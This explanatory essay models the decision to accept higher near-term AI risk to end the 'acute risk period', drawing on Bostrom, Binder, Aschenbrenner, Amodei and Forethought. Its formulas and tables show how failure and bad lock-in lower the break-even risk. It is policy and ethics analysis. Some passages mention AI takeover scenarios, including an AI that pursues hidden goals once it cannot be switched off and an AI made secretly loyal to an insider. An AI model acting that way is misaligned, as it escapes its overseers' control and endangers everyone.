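# Failed exits, partial exits and bad lock-in: how they change the case for a risky AI gamble

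## What is the gamble, and how can it end?

Companies and governments are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Some researchers think such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. The *acute risk period* is the time during which advanced AI could cause such an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. A *secure state* is a lasting condition in which the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is very low. An *exit* is a change that ends the acute risk period by creating a secure state.

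Some proposed exits make the near term more dangerous. They require someone to build very powerful AI soon, before anyone fully understands how to control it, and then use it to make the world safe. *The gamble* is the decision to accept a higher near-term chance of catastrophe to reach an exit. The simplest argument for it compares a short period of high danger with a long period of moderate danger, and assumes that whoever survives the short period is safe afterwards. That assumption leaves out several ways the gamble could end.

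### The heart patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without treatment, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that slowly rises. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom offers this as a correction to writers who liken building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to Russian roulette. A person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, but the patient still has heart disease after declining surgery.

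The patient faces two kinds of risk. *State risk* builds up for as long as one remains in a vulnerable condition, like the patient's daily risk of a fatal attack. At a constant 1 per cent a year, it reaches roughly 40 per cent over fifty years. *Transition risk* is the one-off danger of leaving that condition, like the patient's risk of dying during the operation, and it doesn't grow with the number of years he lives afterwards.

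The comparison needs some adjusting to fit the gamble. In Bostrom's version, the disease is mostly ageing, illness and the other hazards that kill about 170,000 people a day, and the surgery is the launch of superintelligence. He uses his model to examine how long people alive today should wait for a safer launch. In the gamble as defined above, the disease is the acute risk period itself, so AI is the disease as well as the surgery.

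The other, more important adjustment is to add outcomes to Bostrom's simplest model, in which a launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Heart surgery has a wider range of results. A patient can survive a failed bypass but be weaker when the next one is due. The grafts can work for a few years and then close. Or the heart can recover, but a stroke during the operation can leave the patient disabled for life. Each of these outcomes has a counterpart in AI strategy.

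### Who proposes to gamble

The most dramatic version is the *pivotal act*, a single large action, usually with powerful AI, meant to end the acute risk period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, set out the idea in *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He calls the definition "guarded" because he expects people to stretch it and wants to prevent that. He thinks a researcher who learns that her project matters less than she had hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant in some roundabout way. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the alignment problem unchanged.

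Yudkowsky explains the threshold for "pivotal" with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, because it leaves the game largely unchanged. A joker could also stop any ace from ever appearing, which he considers enormously significant but not necessarily good.

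In one of his examples, engineers build an AI that can design molecular machinery, but they forbid it to model human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so each copy can do 10,000 years of work in one calendar year. The copies can then study alignment without hurry and check everything many times over, while little changes in the rest of the world.

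Yudkowsky says that this would not save the world by itself, because the copied researchers might still fail to solve the problem. So an act can be pivotal in his sense without achieving an exit. His definition also covers only acts that succeed. A government that tried something like this and failed would not have performed a pivotal act, so anyone who asks only which pivotal acts are worth performing leaves out the failed attempts.

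The danger in the gamble comes from the AI used to carry it out. An AI too weak to do harm is easy to build, but it would not save anyone. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Most tasks large enough to matter seem to need general intelligence, which is what makes AI dangerous. Arbital's central question is therefore which pivotal act would need only an AI so limited that it is much safer to build than an unrestricted one. The gamble is to accept whatever risk remains after that choice.

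A second group of writers sees states as the main actors. In their account, states seek a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons about twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors would find the submarines and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the missiles.

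Aschenbrenner does not think arms control is a way out, because if a few months' lead can decide everything, any signatory gains too much by cheating. He concludes that an American-led alliance of democracies must get ahead, ideally by about two years, and use part of that lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during the most dangerous period. His exit is a bargain that the alliance would offer China and others once its victory is certain. The alliance would leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits, and they would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

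Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued along similar lines in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Daily Maverick (2024) reads him as saying that AI's promise would come to nothing unless constitutional democracies prevailed, and that they should use AI to make their defences unbreachable. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark says Amodei calls this strategy the "entente", and rejects it as contrary to America's own security interests. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) trace their "US National Project" scenario to Aschenbrenner and Amodei and criticise it step by step. The project must keep its lead, avoid war, avoid building an AI it cannot control, turn better AI into actual dominance, and then avoid a power grab from within. They rate the risks of lost control, war and bad lock-in as high, and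 only misuse as low.

Aschenbrenner would probably deny that his plan adds danger, because he thinks the race is coming anyway and a comfortable lead is the safest way through it. Whether his plan counts as a gamble depends on what would happen without it. The same dispute arises over the third version, in which a private company builds dangerous AI at the front of the field, hoping to make it safe.

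Anthropic is the clearest case because it describes its own position as a bet. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of how its AI model Claude should think and behave, uses the phrase "a calculated bet" for the decision to develop a technology that Anthropic believes could be among the most dangerous in history. The argument for the bet is that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

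On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad coalition attacked the bet in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges that the organisers added: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build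 AI as fast as possible. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatures.

The signatories range from people who want AI stopped to people who want it sooner, so the list is poor evidence about how large the danger is. They share a worry about who ends up in charge. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

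Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, explains the company's reasoning at length. He calls the plan a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them because job candidates and customers reward them. He denies that the plan is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He also objects to comparing AI to a throw of dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how developers build it. He considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

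Amodei concedes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. The dispute mostly depends on the size of that speed-up. If it is small, Anthropic adds little danger to a world that was going to build the technology anyway, but if it is large, the company is helping to create the emergency it wants to manage. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to improve itself so quickly that developers must slow down, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. As a first step, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable AI for 14 days after training. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026)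 likens this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Amodei argues that the world faces less risk with Anthropic in it than without. Even if that is true, the acute risk period could continue, because risk can fall without becoming low and staying low.

### Five endings

All three versions can end in *catastrophe*, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future to AI. The standard example, which Yudkowsky also uses, is an AI built to make paperclips that improves itself and turns everything within reach into paperclips. In a gamble, the AI would more likely be one that its makers built to protect the world but that turned out to pursue some other goal once nobody could switch it off.

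A *failed attempt* is an attempted exit that leaves the world still exposed, perhaps more than before. Suppose a government orders its AI to disable every rival data centre in one night, but the attack reaches only half of them. Nobody dies, but the rivals rebuild underground, expel the inspectors and drop whatever caution they had.

A *partial exit* is an attempt that lowers the danger only somewhat, only for a time, or only for some actors. Inspectors might watch every large data centre but miss the small ones, or a limited AI might block hostile superintelligences for only ten years. Yudkowsky treats a temporary block as nicer than a permanent one. He doesn't explain why, but a permanent block would presumably leave someone, or something, in charge of it forever.

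*Lock-in* is an event after which some feature of the long-run future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change. In *bad lock-in*, the rulers, rules or values that become fixed make the future much worse than it could have been. Aschenbrenner describes a dictator whose robot police and soldiers obey him perfectly, and whose AI systems check every citizen for disloyalty with near-flawless lie detection. Neither a coup nor a popular uprising can remove such a ruler. His country might still be quite safe from rogue AI. Bad lock-in therefore differs from failure, because it can follow an exit that delivered all the security its planners promised.

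The gamblers hope to reach a *good secure state*. Aschenbrenner's bargain would be one if it held. No country would build dangerous AI, the benefits would spread, and nations with different values would keep governing themselves. The bargain would be a partial exit if a small state could cheat without being detected, and bad lock-in if a tyrant later took control of the alliance that enforced it. Nobody could be sure when they signed which of these outcomes they had.

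Philosophers who study the worst risks have long counted some futures in which humanity survives as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. It lists four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and lists unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction. If Aschenbrenner's dictator ruled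 the whole world and his order never ended, the result would fit Bostrom's flawed realisation and Ord's dystopia, even if every person alive survived the takeover. Such a lock-in is an existential catastrophe under both definitions, so an estimate of the gamble's risk that counts only extinction is too low.

Keeping the two apart is still useful, because different mistakes cause them and they need not be equally bad. On a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a good secure state is 1, a bad lock-in might be just above 0, or well above it if the regime is only mediocre. It could be below 0 if the regime filled the future with suffering. The *value of waiting*, W, is the expected value of not gambling now, measured on that scale. The *break-even risk* is the highest immediate chance of catastrophe at which the gamble is at least as good as waiting.

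## Why can a temporary rise in danger look worth accepting?

The simple case for the gamble includes only two of the five endings, catastrophe and a good secure state. Launching at an immediate risk x is then worth 1 − x. The gamble is worth taking if that is at least W, the value of waiting, so the break-even risk is 1 − W. The less waiting is worth, the more danger one should accept. Two models give very different figures for the acceptable risk. In one, it is best to launch superintelligence once the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. In the other, launching at any risk up to 97 per cent is better than never launching.

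### A race between two rates

The lower figure comes from Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom describes as minimalist. Binder asks when humanity should switch on a superintelligence that might kill everyone but would otherwise protect them from bioweapons, nuclear war and hostile AI. Until then, humanity faces a background hazard h, the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. Deployment at time t is fatal with probability p(t), which falls as safety research advances. The only goal is to maximise the chance of reaching a "win-state", in which an aligned superintelligence helps humanity achieve its full potential.

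Humanity has to survive until t and then survive the launch. If h is constant, the chance of lasting until t is e^(−ht), so the chance of winning is

V(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion h and raises the second, the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p. Humanity should therefore wait as long as 1 − p grows by a larger proportion than h each year. Suppose h is 0.1 per cent. It is well worth waiting another year if the extra research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90 to 91 per cent, but humanity should launch now if it would raise the chance only from 99 to 99.05 per cent.

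Now let p fall exponentially at rate k. In a short time the chance of a safe launch rises by kp, while the background hazard costs h(1 − p). The two are equal when

p = h/(k + h),

and that is the risk at the best moment to launch. With k at 10 per cent a year and h at 0.1 per cent, it comes to about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

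The formula no longer includes the starting risk, which affects how long humanity should wait but not the risk it should finally accept. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the wait in this example is about 39 years.

Oddly, the rule allows more risk when safety research is slower. If research is ten times slower, with k at 1 per cent, the acceptable risk rises to about 9 per cent. If research achieves nothing, humanity should launch immediately, however dangerous that is. Binder accepts this. A hazard that never falls below some fixed level will eventually kill everyone, so never launching is worth 0 and any chance of success is better. The conclusion depends on superintelligence being the only way to reduce the hazard.

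It also matters whose survival h measures. A nuclear war could destroy a government and everything it stands for without destroying humanity. A government that fears such a war might put its own hazard at 1 per cent a year, and by the same formula it should then launch at a risk of about 9 per cent. It would be protecting itself by imposing a risk on everyone. If the launch risk again starts at 50 per cent, the government would launch after about 17 years instead of 39, and humanity's chance of reaching the win-state would drop from about 95 to 89 per cent.

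Binder concludes that safety researchers can make the world more dangerous by making a launch safer. If they publish a technique that cuts the risk of a launch from 12 to 7 per cent, a frightened government that would have held back at 12 per cent now goes ahead, although humanity as a whole should still wait until the risk falls to 1 per cent.

In the gamble, h also includes the danger from other people's AI, so it can be much higher than 0.1 per cent. A government might estimate h at 5 per cent a year if it expects a rival to overpower it soon, as Aschenbrenner expects would happen to the democracies if they fell behind. It would then accept a one-in-three risk. Its rival can reason the same way, and each side's haste raises the other's h.

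### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's heart patient faces a similar trade-off, but his hazard is his own death. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring rejuvenation medicine, which would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Remaining life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

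(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom's general condition allows for the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life after success is twice as good as life today, the break-even risk rises from 97 to nearly 99 per cent, and in the 60-year case from 33 to 67 per cent.

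In an economic model by Charles Jones, the prospect of longer life also makes people willing to accept more risk. He told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that halving mortality raises the existential risk people would accept from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. Wealth alone is a weaker reason to accept risk, because each extra dollar matters less to someone already rich, while extra years of life keep much of their value.

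The 97 per cent applies only if people must choose between launching now and never launching. If they can postpone the launch while safety improves, Bostrom finds that the risk they should accept falls sharply. His formula for the best delay implies a risk at launch of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the rate of safety progress. This is almost Binder's rule, with a person's death rate in place of humanity's extinction rate. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Binder's answer for similar progress was 1 per cent. Nearly all of the difference arises because individuals die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, 25 times the extinction rate Binder assumes for humanity.

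Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. The table shows the delays he finds best when safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year.

| What counts | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after success | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
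| Both, and each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add, while the danger of dying soon keeps almost its full weight. If life after success is much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting.

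Bostrom also doubts that progress would be steady. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of superintelligence exists and researchers can study it directly rather than study weaker systems. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and then by 25 per cent over the next year, so it nearly halves in about sixteen months. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. These rates are illustrations, and a researcher who expected no windfall would have less reason to hurry.

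Testing lets the launch date depend on evidence instead of being fixed in advance. Bostrom supposes that a new system's risk is at one of seven levels, from 1 to 99 per cent, and that nobody knows which. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In one scenario they double the average pause, from 1.5 to 3 years, and cut the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leave the risk slightly higher. Testing makes people better off in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4 per cent, and only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on the results.

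### Who is counted

Bostrom counts only people alive now, though he says he would not endorse this standard as the whole of ethics. He notes that his 2003 work reached a very different result because it also counted future generations. On that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile, provided they lower existential risk.

Even a little concern for future people lengthens the recommended delay. One reader of the online version reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model to see how long the launch could be delayed if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. The same sacrifice delayed every launch in Bostrom's main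 table by at least four years.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want, including what they want for people not yet born. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, but he has no survey to show this. Another of Bostrom's readers cites research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This objection doesn't depend on how people view extinction, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Unlike the heart patient, who chooses his own operation, most of the people at risk from a launch would have no say in it.

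In the online discussion, Bostrom told another critic that the 97 per cent figure meant only that life expectancy goes up at any risk below it, and that he never meant it as an "acceptable" risk. That is a fair reading of the formula, but he titled the table containing the figure "Acceptable AI-risk".

### What the simple case takes for granted

In both models, the gambler can't change how much harm waiting does. In Binder's worked example, the hazard stays the same each year until launch, whatever anyone does. In practice, an attempt to get ahead can provoke rivals and raise the hazard for everyone, and treaties or better defences might lower it. Bostrom's model has a similar gap, because people might find a way to live longer without superintelligence. He acknowledges that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably. If everyone could foresee a 90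 per cent fall in age-related decline within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years at current death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

Nobody has also measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) extends the condition used by Binder and Bostrom to an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger AI. He infers the rate of safety progress from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development runs at full speed and about 40 per cent under a strict safety regime. He treats that regime as a year's pause, which implies that each month of research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Halving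 that rate in his equation, with the full-speed risk still at 75 per cent, raises the risk after the same pause to about 57 per cent. So even in the most detailed of these models, the value of waiting depends on a guess about the rate of safety progress.

The models also assume that someone can choose the launch date, though Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls it. He lists ways an attempted pause could backfire, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

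Another assumption is that an attempt either succeeds, kills everyone, or does no lasting harm. Binder assumes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence will manage it, and argues that this is less restrictive than it looks. Suppose nine attempts in ten fail and leave the world as it was. The expected gain from trying is then a tenth as large, but if trying was worthwhile before, it still is. He adds the condition that failure must not be too harmful, which the botched attack on rival data centres violates.

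The argument also requires success to last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the low death rate continues indefinitely after a good launch. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that existential risk would probably stop accumulating once superintelligence exists, either because a catastrophe has happened or because the AI can prevent all further ones. Gan's main calculation likewise stops counting danger once AI surpasses top experts at almost every intellectual task. He reasons that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors, and he considers continuing danger only in an appendix.

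Bostrom's result changes greatly if a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe remains after a successful launch. Life expectancy falls from 1,400 years to about 93, and the break-even risk drops from 97 to 57 per cent.

Finally, both authors assume that every success is a good one. Binder says he ignores the possibility that some win-states are much better than others, and he also leaves out futures full of suffering. Bostrom's formula includes the quality of life after success, but his break-even tables try only values equal to today's, twice as good and ten times as good. Lower values weaken the case quickly. If life after success has a tenth of today's quality, the break-even risk falls from 97 to about 71 per cent. At one thirty-fifth of today's quality it reaches zero, because 1,400 such years are worth no more than 40 ordinary ones. These two figures are not in Bostrom's paper, but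 they follow from his formula. When success brings only 60 years of life, the break-even risk reaches zero at two-thirds of today's quality.

The formula also requires the quality of life after success to be positive. One of Bostrom's readers objected that this leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a world in which the powerful align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If that were the outcome, a life expectancy of 1,400 years would be a reason not to launch.

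## How do failure, partial success and bad lock-in change the calculation?

Surviving the gamble doesn't guarantee success, because some attempts would fail and others would end in bad lock-in. In the simple case, which assumes that everyone who survives wins, the break-even immediate risk is 40 per cent if waiting is worth 0.6. With plausible-looking chances of failure and bad lock-in, it falls to about 10 per cent, and if the locked-in regime is bad enough, no risk is worth taking.

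### Adding the missing endings

Let r be the immediate chance of catastrophe. With probability r the gamble ends there, with a value of 0. With probability 1 − r it leads to one of the other endings:

- a good secure state, with chance s and value 1
- bad lock-in, with chance b and value v, which is negative if the regime is worse than catastrophe
- a failed attempt or partial exit, with chance f and value W′

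The chances s, b and f apply only if the world has avoided catastrophe, so they add up to 1. W′ is the expected value of the future given where the attempt leaves the world. A botched strike on rival data centres would push W′ below W, the value of waiting, because the rivals would then hide their projects and work faster. W′ would be higher than W if the attempt led to inspections that caught most of the dangerous projects.

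The average value of surviving the attempt, A, is

A = s + bv + fW′,

and the whole gamble is worth

(1 − r)A = (1 − r)(s + bv + fW′).

The gamble is at least as good as waiting when (1 − r)A is at least W. Dividing both sides by A and solving for r gives the break-even risk:

1 − W/A = 1 − W/(s + bv + fW′).

If success is certain, A is 1 and the formula reduces to the simple case, 1 − W. Any chance of a worse ending makes A smaller and lowers the break-even risk. If A is below W, the break-even risk is negative, so even a gamble with no chance of catastrophe is worse than waiting.

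The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Waiting is worth 0.6. If the plan avoids catastrophe, it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching a good secure state, a 20 per cent chance of bad lock-in and a 30 per cent chance of failing or only partly succeeding. The regime would be worth 0.1. The world after a failure would be worth 0.5, a little less than if nobody had tried. Then

A = 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67,

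and the break-even risk is 1 − 0.6/0.67, or about 10 per cent. Now suppose the regime is so cruel that v is −0.5. A falls to 0.55, which is less than waiting is worth, and no immediate risk is acceptable, not even zero.

The table shows what happens when one thing changes and the rest of the example stays the same.

| Change to the example | Value of surviving, A | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
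| None | 0.67 | 10% |
| Success is certain | 1 | 40% |
| Ten points of probability move from lock-in to the secure state | 0.76 | 21% |
| Ten points move from failure to the secure state | 0.72 | 17% |
| Ten points move from lock-in to failure | 0.71 | 15% |
| Failure does no harm (W′ = 0.6) | 0.70 | 14% |
| Waiting is worth 0.5 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Waiting is worth 0.7 | 0.67 | none acceptable |
| The regime is worth −0.5 | 0.55 | none acceptable |

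Preventing lock-in helps more than preventing failure. Each point of probability moved from lock-in to the secure state replaces an outcome worth 0.1 with one worth 1. A point moved from failure replaces an outcome worth 0.5, since a good outcome is still possible after a failed attempt. Turning lock-ins into failures also helps, because it raises the value from 0.1 to 0.5. A planner who used these numbers would therefore want the project to collapse if someone tried to seize it, even though the exit would then be lost.

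Binder argued that harmless failures do not affect whether an attempt is worthwhile, which is true if an attempt that fails to produce a superintelligence carries no danger. But here r is the risk of making any attempt, so the gambler takes that risk even when the plan would have failed anyway. With no chance of lock-in, a 50 per cent chance of success and harmless failures, the break-even risk is 25 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

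### Waiting has bad endings too

If bad regimes count against the gamble, they should count in W too. Suppose someone set W at 0.6 because waiting offers a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If survivors of the wait face the same mixture of endings as survivors of the gamble, worth 0.67 on average, then waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.4, and the break-even risk goes back up to 40 per cent. Bad regimes weaken the case for the gamble only if the gamble makes them more likely, or worse, than waiting does.

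There is reason to expect that it would, because many versions of the gamble quickly put enormous power in a few hands. But someone who thinks a dictator will probably win the race if the democracies hold back should give W a low value, and the formula will then favour the gamble.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise recommends comparing safety measures on the full risk of permanent loss, which it divides into two parts. The first is the chance of a specified catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. The second is the chance of a permanent loss without that catastrophe, for example if people slowly hand their decisions to machines and can't take them back. The paper recommends using the full risk because a measure that reduces one part may leave the other unchanged or increase it.

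### Lowering one risk by raising another

Near the break-even point in the example, with r at 10 per cent, cutting r by one percentage point adds 0.0067 to the value of the gamble. Moving one percentage point of probability from bad lock-in to the secure state adds 0.0081. A planner who can make only one of these changes should choose protection against lock-in, even though a catastrophe is the worse outcome.

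*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a more extreme version of this result. It multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future if we survive. In its illustrative figures, survival is 80 per cent likely, but the future we would then get is worth only 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Adding one percentage point to that value therefore does eight times as much good as adding one to the chance of survival.

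Many safety measures affect both. A later Forethought article, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), separates the effects. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nothing changes and K₀ the expected value of the future in that case, and let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities after some action. The action's total effect is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future is without one. In the article's main example, terrorists can make bioweapons that would kill everyone, and governments consider forming a strong world government to stop them. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, permanently making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If K₀ is 1, the gain is 0.01 and the loss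 is 0.05. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent.

The article argues against "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Following it would mean choosing the world government. The rule would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless, because small losses like this one would then be rare. Forethought thinks such a sharp split is unlikely, partly because groups with very different values might divide the future's resources between them. A stable dictatorship could also turn out anywhere from terrible to very good, depending on what the dictator wanted. In the formula, v is the average over all such regimes.

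Governments may soon face the same trade-off over central control of AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. A merger would end the race between Western companies, which might give the project more time for safety. The model might also be harder to steal. Both effects could lower r. But a single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. An insider could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to himself, and the project would have no commercial need to let the rest of the world use its best systems. These changes make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely, which raises b. Secrecy has similar effects on a smaller scale, because measures that keep out spies also prevent inspectors and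 journalists from seeing what insiders are doing.

Suppose a merger halves the immediate risk in the example, from 10 to 5 per cent. The benefit disappears if the merger also moves just four percentage points of probability from the secure state to bad lock-in.

A strong central project might also be more likely to finish the job. Some attempts that would have failed would then succeed, but others would end in tyrannical lock-in. With the example's values, each point that moves from failure to the secure state adds 0.5 of a point to A, and each point that moves from failure to lock-in removes 0.4. The extra strength is worth having if more than about 44 per cent of the failures it prevents become good outcomes. A planner who trusts the people in charge would expect a higher share, but others might, with equal reason, expect a lower one.

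Forethought calls the overall effect of merging very unclear, but guesses that it would be harmful. It expects China to respond by speeding up and by trying harder to steal the technology, so even the reduction in r might be small. The project's founders could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But these would be policies, which a project with enormous power could abandon more easily than it could get rid of competitors.

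The two risks can also decrease together. If the law and other centres of power make it nearly impossible to use AI to seize control of a country, there is less to gain from winning the race and less to fear from losing it, so everyone has less reason to rush. An AI with its own goals would also find fewer ambitious people to bargain with.

### When the chances are linked

So far r and s have each had a single value. But a planner is unsure what kind of world she is in, and r and s may vary together across the possible worlds. Suppose that in half of the worlds that fit her evidence, AI is powerful enough either to end the acute risk period or to kill everyone. In those worlds r is 0.4 and s is 0.9. In the other half AI is weaker than it looks, so r is 0 and s is 0.1.

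The plan has a 32 per cent chance of success, which is the average of 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.9) in the worlds with powerful AI and 10 per cent in the others. Using the average values of r (0.2) and s (0.5) would wrongly give 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

The mistake arises because catastrophe mostly destroys the worlds in which the plan would otherwise have worked. Of the worlds that survive the attempt, only three in eight have powerful AI, so the chance of success among them is 40 per cent instead of 50. The correct value of s in the formula is this lower figure. In general, the true chance of success is the product of the averages minus the covariance of r and s, which measures how far the two rise and fall together and is 0.08 here.

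An error of this size can reverse the decision. Suppose there is no lock-in and every failure leaves a world worth 0.5. A planner who multiplied averages would value the gamble at 0.6, the same as waiting, but its true value is 0.56.

The link between r and s can also be negative, since careful developers might be both less likely to cause a catastrophe and more likely to succeed. If r is 0.4 where s is 0.1, and 0 where s is 0.9, the averages are the same as before but the true chance of success is 48 per cent.

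Links also affect the value of preventing a particular catastrophe, as the economist Phil Trammell pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Perhaps people are becoming permanently more peaceful, or perhaps they will always have periodic outbreaks of war and torture. Deflecting an asteroid saves both kinds of world equally, but preventing a nuclear war mostly saves the violent kind, because the peaceful kind was less likely to need it. Someone who thought a violent future would be worse than none might even oppose preventing the war.

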